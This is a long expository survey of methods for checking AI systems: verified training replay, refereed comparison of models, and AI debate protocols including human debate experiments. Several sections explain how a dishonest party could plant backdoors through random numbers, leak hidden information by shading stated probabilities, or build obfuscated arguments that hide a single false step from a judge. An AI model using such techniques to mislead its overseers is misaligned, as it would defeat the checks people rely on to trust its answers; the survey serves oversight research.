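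Ge, Qu and colleagues (2026) address the accumulation of errors directly in *Towards TEE-Certified DP*. They want to certify that a company added the promised noise during training to protect the privacy of people in the data. A secure area of an ordinary processor adds the noise and rechecks randomly chosen GPU calculations. It rejects any large errors it finds and caps the running total of smaller ones. With high probability, this limits how much error can get past the checks over the whole run. The overhead is 4.4% to 14.9% on language models, but everyone has to trust the secure hardware. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) also reruns parts of the training inside secure hardware and accepts errors below a threshold that depends on the number format.

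A simpler check works for models that are already trained. *DiFR* (2025) compares a provider's output, token by token, with the predictions of a trusted copy that uses the same random seed. It can detect almost perfectly, within 300 tokens, that a provider has substituted a heavily compressed version of the model. Somebody must run the trusted copy, so the method suits a customer with enough hardware for occasional checks better than it suits a weak referee.

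### What a verified run proves

When Verde accepts a model and at least one trainer was honest, the client knows that the specified program, run on the specified data, produces exactly that model's parameters. The client does not learn whether the model is truthful or safe. If the data is full of falsehoods, or if the training method rewards flattery, two honest trainers will produce the same untruthful or flattering model. Their hashes will match, so there will be no dispute. No node in the computation graph calculates whether an answer is true, so the referee cannot check this. Gensyn states the same limit in its description of Verde, which does not claim to detect a model's made-up answers.

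Verifying a run also does not prove that the program does what its designers intended. In an early attempt at training OPEN-1B, a fault in the code set some of the gradients to zero. Donaghy and colleagues found it only because other gradients began to increase slowly after about 116 billion tokens. A replay with the same code would have repeated the fault, so every step would have passed the check.

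Verification makes some kinds of tampering much harder. In one test by Su and colleagues, an attacker changed all ten targeted predictions of an image classifier, while its overall accuracy fell only from 93.14% to 93.06%. Ordinary benchmarks would not reveal this, but an exact replay of the altered steps would, because the attacker departed from the declared procedure. Replay would not expose a backdoor already in the client's data or program. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) adds that a trainer who follows the prescribed algorithm can still plant a backdoor by manipulating its random numbers. The specification therefore has to fix the random numbers too. OPEN-1B does this by deriving all of them from the published seed 42.

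Donaghy and colleagues go further and write that an auditor can be "absolutely certain which biases may be present" in OPEN-1B. The auditor can be certain which documents the model was trained on and in what order, but replaying the arithmetic does not help the auditor find out what the model learned from those 400 billion tokens. Finding that out takes a different kind of investigation.

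## Deciding which of two models is more accurate

Exact replay can confirm how a company trained a model, but a customer choosing between two finished models wants to know which makes fewer mistakes. *Refereed Learning*, by Canetti, Linder and Wagaman (2025, revised in March 2026), uses two competing provers to determine this. In its motivating example, a researcher has two models that predict how proteins interact. Checking one prediction can mean synthesising the proteins, purifying them and imaging them with an electron microscope, so the researcher can check very few predictions.

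The protocol for two servers verifies a fully specified program on an input that the referee can read, so it does not apply directly to comparing two models. The referee has black-box access to the models, meaning that it can submit an input and see the output, but it may know nothing about how they work. Each input is a string of d bits, so there are 2^d possible inputs, too many for the referee to try.

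The ground truth is the function that gives the correct answer for every input. A model's zero-one loss is the probability that it answers wrongly on an input drawn from some known distribution. The referee has the help of two provers, at least one of them honest, and must pick a model whose loss is at most 1 + ε times the better model's. It may fail with a small probability that it sets in advance. If ε is 0.1 and the better model errs on ten inputs in a billion, the referee may accept a model that errs on eleven but not one that errs on twelve.

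A referee who accepts a fixed margin of, say, one percentage point could test both models on a random sample of on the order of ten thousand inputs. But if the error rates are ten and twelve in a billion, a sample of that size would almost certainly contain no errors. A single prover would not solve this problem, because the referee would still have to look up the ground truth for almost every input.

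### Drawing a fair sample of disagreements

Where the two models give the same answer, they are both right or both wrong, so only the inputs on which they disagree can separate them. If the possible answers are yes and no, exactly one model is wrong at each disagreement. Suppose the worse model has more than twice the loss of the better one. The better model is then wrong on fewer than a third of the disagreements, and in general on fewer than 1/(2 + ε) of them. (The published proof assumes that exactly one model is wrong however many answers are possible. With three or more, both can be wrong at once, but the worse model still errs often enough for the comparison to work.)

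A referee that can draw disagreements at random therefore needs only a moderate sample. For a 1% chance of failure, the paper's formula gives about 660 disagreements for a factor of two and about 32,500 for a factor of 1.1. These numbers don't depend on how rare the disagreements are.

Drawing a sample of disagreements is harder. The referee will not find a very rare disagreement by chance, and if it asks the provers for examples, a dishonest one will choose those that favor its preferred model. When all inputs are equally likely, the referee can instead treat the disagreements as a list in numerical order. It picks a random position, say the 412th, and asks the provers which input is there. It runs both models on that input to confirm that they disagree, and then has to confirm that exactly 411 disagreements come earlier. It also has to know how long the list is. Both numbers are sums over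 a vast range of inputs, in which each disagreement counts as 1 and every other input as 0.

### The certifiable sum

The certifiable sum is a procedure for checking such a total while evaluating hardly any of its terms:

1. One prover states the total, along with separate totals for the inputs that start with 0 and those that start with 1.
2. The referee checks that the two halves add up to the total, and passes the figures to the other prover.
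3. The other prover names a half whose figure is wrong.
4. The first prover splits that half in two by the next bit, and the procedure repeats. After d rounds only one input is left, and the referee evaluates it.

Suppose d = 3 and the models disagree on 001, 100 and 110. The true total is 3, but a dishonest prover claims 4.

| Inputs in dispute | Dishonest prover's figures | True figures | Honest prover names |
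|---|---|---|---|
| All eight | 4 = 1 + 3 | 3 = 1 + 2 | Those starting with 1 |
| Starting with 1 | 3 = 1 + 2 | 2 = 1 + 1 | Those starting with 11 |
| Starting with 11 | 2 = 1 + 1 | 1 = 1 + 0 | 111 |

The dishonest prover has now committed itself to saying that the two models disagree on 111. The referee runs both models on 111, sees that they agree, and rejects the claim.

This works for any false total. If two figures add up to a false total, at least one of them is false, so the honest prover can always name a half whose figure is false. That figure becomes the next false total. If the prover making the claims is honest, all its figures are true and the last check succeeds whichever halves its opponent names. The referee runs the procedure twice, with the provers swapping roles, and accepts a total that passes the last check. It evaluates two points in all. For inputs of 100 bits, each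 run takes 100 rounds, with a few numbers exchanged per round.

The certifiable sum needs no cryptography, unlike bisection over state hashes. The referee can evaluate any point of the sum for itself, so a dishonest prover has no starting state to falsify, and even unlimited computing power would not help it cheat.

### One query to the ground truth

In the basic protocol, the referee looks up the correct answer to every disagreement in its sample, which for the protein researcher would mean about 660 experiments. If the provers can run experiments too, the referee needs to run at most one. It asks both provers for each answer and accepts it if they agree. The first time they disagree, it runs that experiment itself, and from then on it relies on the prover that was right. It can delegate its questions about the models and the distribution in the same way, so it makes at most one query of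 any kind.

With this addition, Canetti, Linder and Wagaman obtain their main result. For zero-one loss, the referee makes one query and picks a model whose loss is at most 1 + ε times the better model's. For a fixed chance of failure, the referee's running time and the communication grow polynomially with d and 1/ε.

Each prover still has to do all the experiments. The shortcut also assumes that the same query always returns the same answer. If repeated measurements of one protein can differ, two honest provers may contradict each other, as two honest trainers do when their GPUs round differently.

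The guarantee is weaker when some mistakes are worse than others. A single input could then account for most of a model's loss, and a uniform random sample of disagreements would probably miss it. The referee therefore samples disagreements in proportion to how far apart the two models' answers are. If the answers are far apart, at least one of them must be far from the truth. The chosen model's loss is then at most 3 + ε times the better model's.

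The referee must also be able to choose which input it checks. Suppose that it receives only random inputs with their correct answers, and that one model is perfect and the other is wrong on a single input, which comes up once in a million draws. A dishonest prover can follow the honest strategy as though the flawed model were the perfect one. The referee can't tell the two provers apart until that input appears in its sample, which takes about a million draws, so having two provers doesn't reduce the number of draws it needs.

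### What the honest prover has to know

The honest prover has to know the true totals to name the wrong half. In the two-server protocol, the honest server had already done the disputed computation. Here the totals cover 2^d inputs, and in general the only way to get them is to evaluate both models on every input. For 100-bit inputs, this would take about 40,000 years on a machine that evaluated a billion billion inputs per second.

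No protocol can avoid this in general. Suppose each model answers yes on one secret input and no on all others, with the two secret inputs chosen at random. The ground truth is identical to one of the models, so that model has zero loss. Any multiple of zero is zero, so the referee must pick that model however loose the allowed factor is. But until someone tries one of the secret inputs, both models and the ground truth answer no, and the referee can't tell which model is right. Finding a secret input takes on the order of 2^d queries. With 100-bit inputs, a trillion queries would have about one chance in 600 million billion of hitting either secret.

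Suppose a dishonest prover claims that these two models never disagree, so that the total is 0 and each half is 0. The honest prover is almost certain that this is false, because it knows that each model has a secret random input and that two such inputs almost never coincide. But it doesn't know which half to name. If it guesses in every round, it ends at a secret input with probability 2 in 2^d. The dishonest prover doesn't know the secret inputs either, but it can make its false claim without them.

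### If the provers can read the models

This argument treats the models as black boxes. A prover that can read a model's code might find a shortcut, but Canetti, Linder and Wagaman show that no shortcut works for all models unless 3-SAT has a fast algorithm. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether d true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy every clause in a formula. Each clause contains three conditions on single variables and is satisfied if at least one of them holds. 3-SAT is NP-complete, so a fast algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP.

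A protocol for comparing models can be turned into an algorithm for 3-SAT:

1. From the formula, build two models. The first answers yes if the input satisfies the formula and sets the first variable to true. The second answers yes if the input satisfies the formula and sets the first variable to false.
2. Toss a coin to decide which model is the ground truth, then simulate the whole protocol, including both provers and the referee.
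3. Repeat this a fixed number of times and count how often the referee picks the model that the coin chose.

If some setting satisfies the formula, the chosen model has zero loss and the other does not, so the referee must pick the chosen one at least two times in three. If no setting satisfies the formula, both models always answer no, so the referee learns nothing about the coin and is right half the time. Counting how often the referee is right therefore shows, with a limited chance of error, whether the formula can be satisfied. If the provers and the referee could all finish quickly, 3-SAT would be easy. The proof doesn't establish which of them must be slow, but delegation is only useful if the referee is fast, so the provers must do the slow work.

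When *Refereed Learning* was last revised, in March 2026, researchers widely assumed that 3-SAT takes exponential time. The precise form of this assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, states that for some constant c > 0, every algorithm needs time 2^(cn) on formulas with n variables. In October 2026 an OpenAI model refuted the hypothesis. Anthropic published a separate refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), using a core algorithm that an internal Claude model had found without human input. Lance Fortnow's blog post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) explains that the exponent in OpenAI's algorithm grows in proportion to n log log n / √(log n). This exponent grows slightly more slowly than n, but the algorithm's running time is still far from polynomial.

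The reduction therefore no longer shows that provers who can read the models need time 2^(cd), but it still shows that a protocol in which everyone runs in polynomial time would give a fast randomised algorithm for every problem in NP. No such protocol exists if P differs from NP and, as most theorists believe, random choices cannot make hard problems easy. P versus NP remains open. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Fortnow expects the two classes to differ but no proof to arrive soon.

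The new algorithms matter more directly for the honest prover, because both also count the settings that satisfy a formula. If the two models are themselves 3-SAT formulas and all inputs are equally likely, the number of disagreements is the number of settings that satisfy the first formula plus the number that satisfy the second, minus twice the number that satisfy both. In theory, an honest prover could now get its totals in less than 2^(cd) time for any constant c, but this changes nothing in practice. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that OpenAI's algorithm is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which includes every input that fits in any computer's memory. Fortnow's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) likewise predicts that no version of it will beat the standard method in today's practical solvers. The needle-in-a-haystack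 bound needs no hardness assumption, so it would hold even if P equalled NP.

### When honest provers can keep up

Some models have a structure that makes the totals easy to compute. A j-junta is a yes-or-no function that depends on only j of its input bits. Suppose inputs have 1,000 bits, all inputs are equally likely, and each model depends on ten known bits. Together the models depend on at most twenty bits, so a prover can try every setting of those bits, at most about a million. Each setting matches the same number of full inputs, so the prover gets every total it needs by counting settings and multiplying by that number.

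In general, the provers' work grows with 2^(2j), which is polynomial in d when j is proportional to log d. A referee without provers would need time of order 2^j, so delegating saves it work, although the provers do at least that much.

The referee doesn't need to know in advance which bits matter, because the provers can show it. For each relevant bit, a prover can supply two inputs that differ only in that bit and on which the model gives different answers, and the referee can confirm this with two queries. A dishonest prover therefore can't make an irrelevant bit look relevant, and the honest prover makes sure that no relevant bit is left out.

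Honest provers can also be efficient for arbitrary models if the referee tolerates a fixed extra error, η, on top of the factor 1 + ε. The referee then draws random inputs and keeps those on which the models disagree, and the provers only have to look up the correct answers. The referee needs roughly 1/η draws for each disagreement. If the models disagree on less than a fraction η of inputs, it may miss the difference between them. Canetti, Linder and Wagaman want the stricter guarantee, without η, for uses such as medical imaging and finance, where very small differences in accuracy can matter. Backdoors are another reason to want it, since a random sample is unlikely to include the secret trigger.

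Canetti, Linder and Wagaman describe AI debate as a related field with very different methods and goals. Their referee can settle the last disagreement by testing one input, whereas a human judge may have no such test. The certifiable sum is still closer to debate than the two-server protocol is, because one party has to point to the other's mistake. The theorems assume that the honest prover can do this, however much computation it takes, so the search never fails and the referee's work stays small. A prover with a realistic budget may know that a claim is false but lose the dispute because it can't find the mistake.

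## Debate over a fully written-out argument

An honest party can always find the mistake in a false argument if its opponent has to write out every step and it can afford to redo them. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, build a form of debate on this condition. In its simplest version:

1. One AI, called A, writes out the full transcript of an argument or computation, ending with its answer.
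2. The other, B, points to one step that it says is wrong.
3. The referee checks only that step. If the step is wrong, B wins, and otherwise A wins.

If A's answer is true, A can write a transcript with no mistakes for B to point to. If the answer is false, at least one step is wrong, and B can find it by redoing the work. The two servers in Canetti and colleagues' work do something close to this, although the 2023 paper does not cite them and draws on older results about PSPACE. The 2023 paper differs from the earlier work in that a step can consist of asking a person for a judgment. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* later counts refereed delegation among the earlier models with competing provers.

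### Asking a person as one step of a program

Brown-Cohen and colleagues represent a task as a program, M, whose instructions may be in ordinary language. At any point, M can send a yes-or-no question to an oracle, a black box that returns the answer in a single step. The oracle here stands for human judgment, though it can also stand for a search engine or a sensor. The correct answer to the task is whatever M would output if people answered all of its questions.

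The paper's example is a review of research on whether caffeine improves learning in college students. The researcher gives the AI a plan to search the literature, leave out studies with clear methodological flaws, and keep only randomised trials that measured final exam performance after at least six weeks. The AI should then combine the results with a standard statistical model and examine why the studies differ. Most of this is mechanical, but deciding whether a flaw is "clear" takes judgment. If the search finds 2,000 studies, carrying out the full plan could require 2,000 human judgments.

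In the debate, A predicts what people would say about each study, carries out the plan on those predictions, and quotes the passages that support them. B makes its own predictions and objects to one of A's. The referee, a simple program that can put questions to people, then asks about that one study. The debaters thus consult the oracle by predicting human answers, and may lie about their predictions, while the referee consults it by asking real people. Only the referee's questions take up people's time.

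People answer questions only while the AI is in training. Once it is in use, A's answer stands unless B points out a flaw, much like a claim on an optimistic rollup.

Either the researcher or A can propose the plan. If A proposes it, A also justifies each part before carrying it out, and the transcript covers the checking of that justification too. More generally, A can propose any solution that people could check given enough time.

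### Halving the dispute without hashes

If A's transcript is too long for the referee to store, the debaters can bisect it. Theorem 5.1 in the 2023 paper covers any program that takes T steps and uses S cells of memory. An honest debater needs time of order T log T, the referee needs time of order S log T, and people answer a constant number of questions. The proof uses the same bisection as the protocol for two servers, except that only A makes claims and A sends whole states instead of hashes. At each midpoint, B runs the program that far and picks the first half if A's state is false and the second half if it is true. The referee executes the one remaining step, asking a person if the step requires it. Over the whole debate, B does about as much work as running the program once. An honest A also runs the program once and reads off the states it needs to send.

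For a computation with a one-gigabyte state and a trillion steps, the referee would receive about 40 gigabytes, compared with a few kilobytes in the hash-based protocol. But the proof does not depend on hash collisions being hard to find, so a dishonest debater with unlimited computing power still loses. The honest debater and the referee both need only modest computing power, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues call the method doubly efficient.

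In the version where B points directly to a disputed step, the referee reads only that step and the parts of the transcript it uses, not whole states. This takes time of order l log T, where l is the length of a question to the oracle. The transcript must stay fixed after A writes it, which is easy to arrange when the trainer runs both debaters and can store what they write.

### When people give different answers

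People often disagree about whether a flaw is clear. Two honest debaters could then write different transcripts, much as two honest trainers with different GPUs can end up with different models. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024), in the conference version of the paper, therefore treat each question as one put to a randomly chosen person, so that every question has some probability of getting a yes. Each step of the debate now works like this:

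1. A states the probability of a yes, for instance 3/4 that a person would find a clear flaw in a given study.
2. A and B each supply a random number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They add the two numbers and drop the whole part of the sum.
3. If the result is at most A's probability, the transcript continues with a yes, and otherwise with a no.
4. B can stop the debate and dispute the probability. The referee then puts the question to many people and compares the share who say yes with A's figure.

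If A supplies 0.62 and B supplies 0.55, the sum is 1.17, and dropping the whole number leaves 0.17. This is below 0.75, so A records a clear flaw and leaves the study out. Without the joint draw, A could state an honest 3/4 for every doubtful study and then record whichever answers suited its conclusion. As long as one debater picks its number at random, the other can't influence the result.

The referee has to tolerate small errors in A's probabilities, so a dishonest debater, like a dishonest trainer, could err slightly in the same direction at every step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues guard against this by requiring the program M to be K-Lipschitz, meaning that changing each of the oracle's probabilities by at most δ changes the probability of M's final answer by at most Kδ. They set the tolerance so that the accepted errors together can shift that probability by at most 1/150.

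The 2024 version contrasts two statistics to show what the condition excludes. Suppose 1,000 people answer a yes-or-no question and each answer has a 0.1% chance of being wrong. These errors hardly change the share who say yes. But if M reports whether the number of yes answers is odd or even, it will be wrong about 43% of the time. No protocol can make such a program much more useful, since its output would mean little even if real people answered every question.

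Programs that are more useful can also fail the condition. Brown-Cohen and colleagues motivate their work with laws and contracts, in which a misplaced comma has cost companies and governments millions. Suppose M asks one person about each of 1,000 clauses and accepts the contract only if all of them approve. If 99.9% of people would approve each clause, the contract still passes only 37% of the time, and K is over 600. M could instead ask several people about each clause and follow the majority. The outcome would then be far more stable, provided most people agree about each clause, but the transcript would be longer.

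The number of questions the referee asks grows with K², so the protocol saves work only if K is well below the square root of T. Even when K is 1, the published protocol requires 192 × 150² × ln 100, or about 20 million, questions for a single disputed step. These constants appear to suit the proof more than practical use, and the version the group formalised in Lean, a proof-checking program, has different ones. However, the tolerance alone is demanding. When A says 3/4, the true share must lie between about 74.8% and 75.2%, and an ordinary opinion poll would need roughly a quarter of a million respondents for a margin of error that small.

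An honest A wins at least 60% of debates if M would say yes at least two times in three, and an honest B wins at least 60% if M would say yes at most one time in three. Repeating the debate about 130 times and taking the majority result would reduce the chance of error to 1%. The honest debater must also predict human opinion to within about a tenth of a percentage point at every step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that AI systems may not be able to do this.

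Random disagreement is easier to deal with than a mistake that most people share. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that these models treat human judgments as defining what is correct, whereas a real person may make a mistake when checking. In a post about systematic human error, Irving says the underlying assumption is that M would give a safe answer if run in full. Suppose nine people in ten would overlook a certain statistical flaw in a study. A can then correctly predict that they would approve the study, B has no false prediction to dispute, and the flawed study stays in the review.

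### Twenty-three bits for a million gates

The referee's reading can be measured separately from its questions to people. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, define debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits that a referee must read to decide a debate correctly. For a problem that a circuit can solve, they show that log₂(size) + 3 bits are enough, where the size is the number of gates. With a million gates, the debate runs as follows:

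1. Alice claims that the output is 0 and writes down the value of every gate, a million bits in total.
2. Bob names a gate whose value does not follow from its inputs. Naming one gate in a million takes 20 bits.
3. The referee reads those 20 bits, then Alice's value for the gate and her values for its two inputs.

If Bob names an AND gate with inputs 1 and 0, and Alice has written 1 as its value, the referee rules against her after reading 23 bits. (If all her gates are correct but the output gate shows 1, Bob names that one, because it contradicts her claim.)

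This is close to optimal. A referee that reads q bits, choosing each based on what it has already read, has fewer than 2^q positions it could possibly read. If the answer depends on every bit of a million-bit input, all of those bits must be among these positions, so the referee needs at least about 20 reads. Letting it choose at random can lower this number by at most three.

A similar trick shortens almost any debate. If the referee would normally run a long calculation to reach its verdict, Alice can write out that calculation, and Bob can point to an error in it. The 2026 paper uses this to show that reading a number of bits proportional to log n is enough for every problem that debate can efficiently decide. But the trick requires everyone to know the referee's calculation gate by gate, which nobody does when the referee is a person. The paper also gives the debaters unlimited computing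 power and leaves questions put to people as an open problem. Its 23 bits therefore measure only how much of the transcript the referee has to read, and a single judgment in the literature review could still take an expert a whole day.

### Why a human answer can stay a black box

In complexity theory, a result relativises if it still holds when every party has access to the same oracle. Bisection and pointing to a step both relativise. The referee checks a disputed step by carrying it out, and if the step is a question to a person, the referee asks that person. Neither the referee nor the debaters need a formula for how people reach their answers.

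Polynomial methods, such as the one-round protocol for shallow circuits, need the computation written as a circuit because they turn each gate into a formula and check it at values other than 0 and 1. For example, "x and y" becomes the product xy, which equals 84 modulo 101 when x is 37 and y is 5. A person can say whether a study has a clear flaw, but no question about a study corresponds to an input of 37.

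This affects some of the best-known theorems in the field, including IP = PSPACE, which states that a single prover can convince an efficient referee of any true answer to a problem in PSPACE. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that this theorem fails when the computation can consult certain oracles. With two competing provers, the result holds for any oracle, which is a strong theoretical reason to have a second debater.

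Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, try to use only one prover. They object that debate assumes, perhaps unrealistically, two AIs of equal ability, one of them truthful. They cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no single-prover method works for every computation with an oracle. For example, if the outcome depends on each of a million human answers, the referee must check them all. But a single prover is enough if the computation is robust, meaning that the outcome stays the same when a small fraction ε of the answers is wrong. In one of their protocols, which is secure against cheating provers with limited computing power, the referee needs to ask only on the order of 1/ε questions. If the oracle is a low-degree polynomial, one question is enough.

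A review of 2,000 studies may well be robust, since a few misjudged studies would rarely change its conclusion. A contract usually isn't robust, because one bad clause can ruin it. A referee that checks a few clauses at random will probably miss the bad one, but a second debater that has read the whole contract can point to it.

### The cost of writing everything out

In these theorems, T is the length of the argument, counted in steps that a person could judge. The honest debater has to write or redo every step, even if it could find the answer with much less work. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this a key limitation of their results, and *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* says that the method can solve only a limited class of problems.

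Some of an AI's reasoning might not break down into steps that people could judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a blog post by members of the same group, addresses this concern with the extended Church-Turing thesis, which holds that a Turing machine can carry out any computation with at most a polynomial slowdown. The AI's reasoning and human judgment are both computations, so a version of the reasoning that people can judge should be at most polynomially longer than the AI's own.

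The post then acknowledges that even a polynomial increase can be impractical. If the human version takes the square of the number of steps the AI needs, an argument of a million steps becomes one of a trillion. At a thousand steps per second, the AI would finish its own version in 17 minutes and the human version in almost 32 years. The post also considers an AI that has learned an efficient shortcut from its training data. Justifying the shortcut to a person might require going through about as much evidence as the whole training set contains.

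The thesis may also provide the wrong kind of transcript. A neural network computes its answer through a long series of additions and multiplications, and a person could check any one of them. A transcript of this arithmetic would meet the requirement that people can judge every step, but it would show only that the network produced the answer, as an accepted result in Verde does. To show that the answer is true, the steps must be reasons for it, and the thesis doesn't guarantee that a short chain of such reasons exists.

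As a remedy, A could write a short argument in its own terms and break down only the steps that B disputes. But B may then know that some step is wrong without being able to tell which.

### What a correct verdict leaves open

A debater with the right answer can often choose among many sound arguments. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) examine what it can do with that freedom in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*. In their example, a debater can prove that a bridge is unsafe, but it selects evidence that also suggests neglected maintenance as the cause. The judge reaches the correct verdict but may also form a belief about maintenance that nobody has debated.

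Holland and colleagues analyse a simple form of this in the protocol for uncertain human answers. The debater knows a hidden yes-or-no fact that is not part of the question. At every step, it raises its stated probability by a small amount Δ if the fact is true and lowers it by Δ if the fact is false. They prove that if Δ is below 1/(2400K), this changes the debater's chance of winning by less than 1.5 percentage points. The information the transcript reveals about the fact grows at least in proportion to Δ²T, until it levels off. If K is 1 and Δ is close to the limit, the transcript reveals a substantial part of the secret after on the order of six million steps.

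This leak is slow and reaches only someone who sees the whole transcript, such as an auditor. But if B disputes a step, the exact digits of the probability A stated there can be enough to reveal the fact. Both results measure what an observer could work out from the messages, not whether a person would notice the signal or be swayed by it, so they are weaker evidence for the kind of influence in the bridge example.

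As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues let B challenge the average error over the last W steps as well as the error in a single step. An honest A still wins at least 60% of the debates it should win, while one that shades its probabilities by 1/(150K√W) or more wins less than 1%. To catch shading of 1/(2400K), the window must cover 256 steps. The referee must ask people about every one of those steps, which takes more than 560 times as many questions as a dispute over one step. Even then, the check detects only probabilities that differ from what people would say, so the debater in the bridge example could state every probability accurately and still choose which evidence to present.

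## Debate by breaking a question into subquestions

When a full argument is too long to write out, the debaters can write out only the parts they disagree about. One debater answers the question and supports the answer with a few subclaims. The other picks a subclaim to dispute, the first supports it with further subclaims, and so on until the disputed claim is simple enough for a person to judge. If every claim rests on ten others, an argument six levels deep ends in a million small claims, but the judge sees only 60 claims in total. This works as long as the opponent of a false answer can pick out a false subclaim at every level.

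### Physics questions for lay judges

*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debates between people that they ran at OpenAI in the second half of 2019. The debaters understood physics that the judges did not. One debater honestly defended the right answer, and the other defended a clearly worse one. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short problems that take careful thought but little mathematics. One asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. (It stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight in water.) The goal was for judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with the debate.

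The first debates were free exchanges of short statements, and they worked badly. Judges hired online rushed through them, but smart and motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate were not reliable either. Dishonest debaters avoided awkward questions. When an honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice varied in density, the opponent pretended not to understand and asked a question back. Barnes and colleagues therefore moved to a structured format:

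1. Both debaters support their positions at the same time, with two to four claims in at most 250 characters.
2. Each may object to any of the other's claims, or to the way they fit together.
3. Each concedes or challenges the objections to its own argument.
4. One challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round.
5. When no challenged objection is left, or the debate reaches a depth limit, the judge decides the final round. Whoever wins it wins the debate.

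In their worked example, the dishonest debater claims that there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight. The next round is about a supporting claim that there are five primes up to 10, and the one after that is about a claim that two of them lie between 5 and 10. The judge then only has to see that 7 is the only prime there. The dishonest debater might try to escape by saying that "between" includes 5. To prevent this, the honest debater can question a copy of the opponent saved right after it wrote the claim. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument is under attack, so it can't choose the most convenient meaning. (Human debaters can't be copied, so they went back and replayed the debate when an answer came as a surprise.)

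Under a later rule, debaters lost a small part of their score each time they chose which claim to pursue. Barnes explained in a 2021 podcast interview with Filan that the debaters know which line of attack will expose a lie, but the judge doesn't. An honest debater recovers the lost points by reaching the flaw, while a dishonest one that attacks a sound argument keeps losing points and gains nothing.

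One of the 2019 debates showed what happens when the honest debater doesn't know where the flaw is. The question was whether water squirts equally far from two pipes. Barnes, who played both sides, was sure that the distances would be equal if no energy were lost, because otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. The opposing argument used Bernoulli's principle, which links faster flow to lower pressure, to suggest that one pipe had higher pressure and its water would go further. As the honest debater, Barnes was fairly sure that this argument was wrong but could not find the mistake. Under the rules, an argument stood if the opponent could not show a flaw in it.

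The judge might still have preferred the perpetual motion argument because it is simpler, but Barnes and colleagues did not want to rely on this. They wanted the judge to decide one very small claim, which they expected to work better in unfamiliar subjects than comparing two large arguments.

### A recipe for hiding an error

In 2020 Barnes and Christiano reported that, as far as they could tell, a debater could build an argument of this kind for every physics question they were studying. Their examples concerned an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. The recipe is roughly this:

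1. Start with an answer to defend, whether or not it is true.
2. Choose a related subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong. It should sound like something an honest debater would say, and it should be substantial enough to support the answer.
3. Argue that the subclaim is true and that it implies the answer.
4. Defend these claims in the same way, and repeat.

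At 50%, the opponent can only guess whether to attack the subclaim or the step from the subclaim to the answer. It would attack the subclaim if the subclaim were almost certainly false, and the step if the subclaim were almost certainly true. After many repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or is allowed to assume many false claims, which make the false answer easy to defend.

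Barnes and Christiano work through a small case in formal logic. Let F be a false conclusion, and let A, B and C be claims that nobody in the debate can check, each as likely to be true as false. They could be about digits of pi that nobody has computed. A statement of the form "if P, then Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false. The argument for F looks like this:

- **F**
  - **Claim 1:** A.
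    - **1.1:** If B, then A. (False if A is false and B is true.)
    - **1.2:** If 1.1 is true, then A. (False if A and B are both false.)
  - **Claim 2:** If A, then F.
    - **2.1:** If C, then claim 2. (False if A and C are both true.)
    - **2.2:** If 2.1 is true, then claim 2. (False if A is true and C is false.)

The two claims in each pair imply the claim above them, so each step is valid. Exactly one of the four end claims is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. The debater uses "if B, then A" instead of B alone because the conditional is true whenever A is true. Splitting a true claim this way gives two true claims, and splitting a false one gives one true and one false, so there is only one false end claim however often the debater repeats the process. After ten levels there are 1,024 end claims, and an opponent who guesses at every fork has one chance in 1,024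 of reaching the false one.

Estimates can hide an error just as well. Barnes and colleagues describe a dispute over a count, much like the certifiable sum used to compare two models, except that the honest party doesn't know all the totals. Both debaters know the count for a whole range and can count short stretches exactly, but they can only estimate the counts in between. Suppose the true count is 1,000,000 and the dishonest debater claims 1,000,008. It estimates the count for each half of the range, then raises both estimates by the same amount so that they add up to its claim. On average each half is now too high by four, and the opponent can't tell which half to attack. At the next level the average excess is two, then one, and so on. If the estimates are good, ten halvings leave roughly eight wrong counts among 1,024 short stretches. An opponent choosing halves at random would reach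 one of them less than 1% of the time.

### What the judge sees

An honest debater facing an obfuscated argument and a dishonest one facing a sound argument make the same complaint, and checking individual claims rarely shows which of them is right. Every claim in the sound argument is correct, and so is almost every claim in the obfuscated one. If there is one error among 1,000 claims, 50 random checks would find it 5% of the time, and the judge would need 950 checks for a 95% chance of finding it. Barnes and Christiano point out that anyone who can make that many checks doesn't need a complicated debate. The debaters could instead write out their whole arguments, and a model trained to imitate human judges could go through them.

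Asking the debaters how confident they are in each claim helps very little. An honest debater who knows that one of 1,000 claims is false, but not which, should give each of them 99.9%. Barnes and Christiano give two examples of honest arguments, each with about 30 claims even though less than half of the argument is written out. The debaters' largest disagreement over an end claim is between about 100% and 96%. Debaters earn points under a logarithmic scoring rule, which rewards accurate probabilities. If the honest debater says 99.9% and the opponent says 96%, the honest debater scores higher on average only when the judge is at least 98.9% sure of the claim. Barnes and Christiano think this is probably too much to ask of a judge.

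Judges also can't distrust arguments just for being long and complicated, because honest ones can be just as long. An expert often reaches an answer through intuition and shortcuts, and has to replace these with many small steps for someone who doesn't share them. The expert may also feel that the opponent's approach is needlessly messy, but this feeling comes from having solved many similar problems and is hard to justify in a debate. Barnes told Filan that a strange argument about mechanics might look suspicious, since arguments from energy are usually simpler, but that in quantum physics Barnes would have no idea what a reasonable argument looks like.

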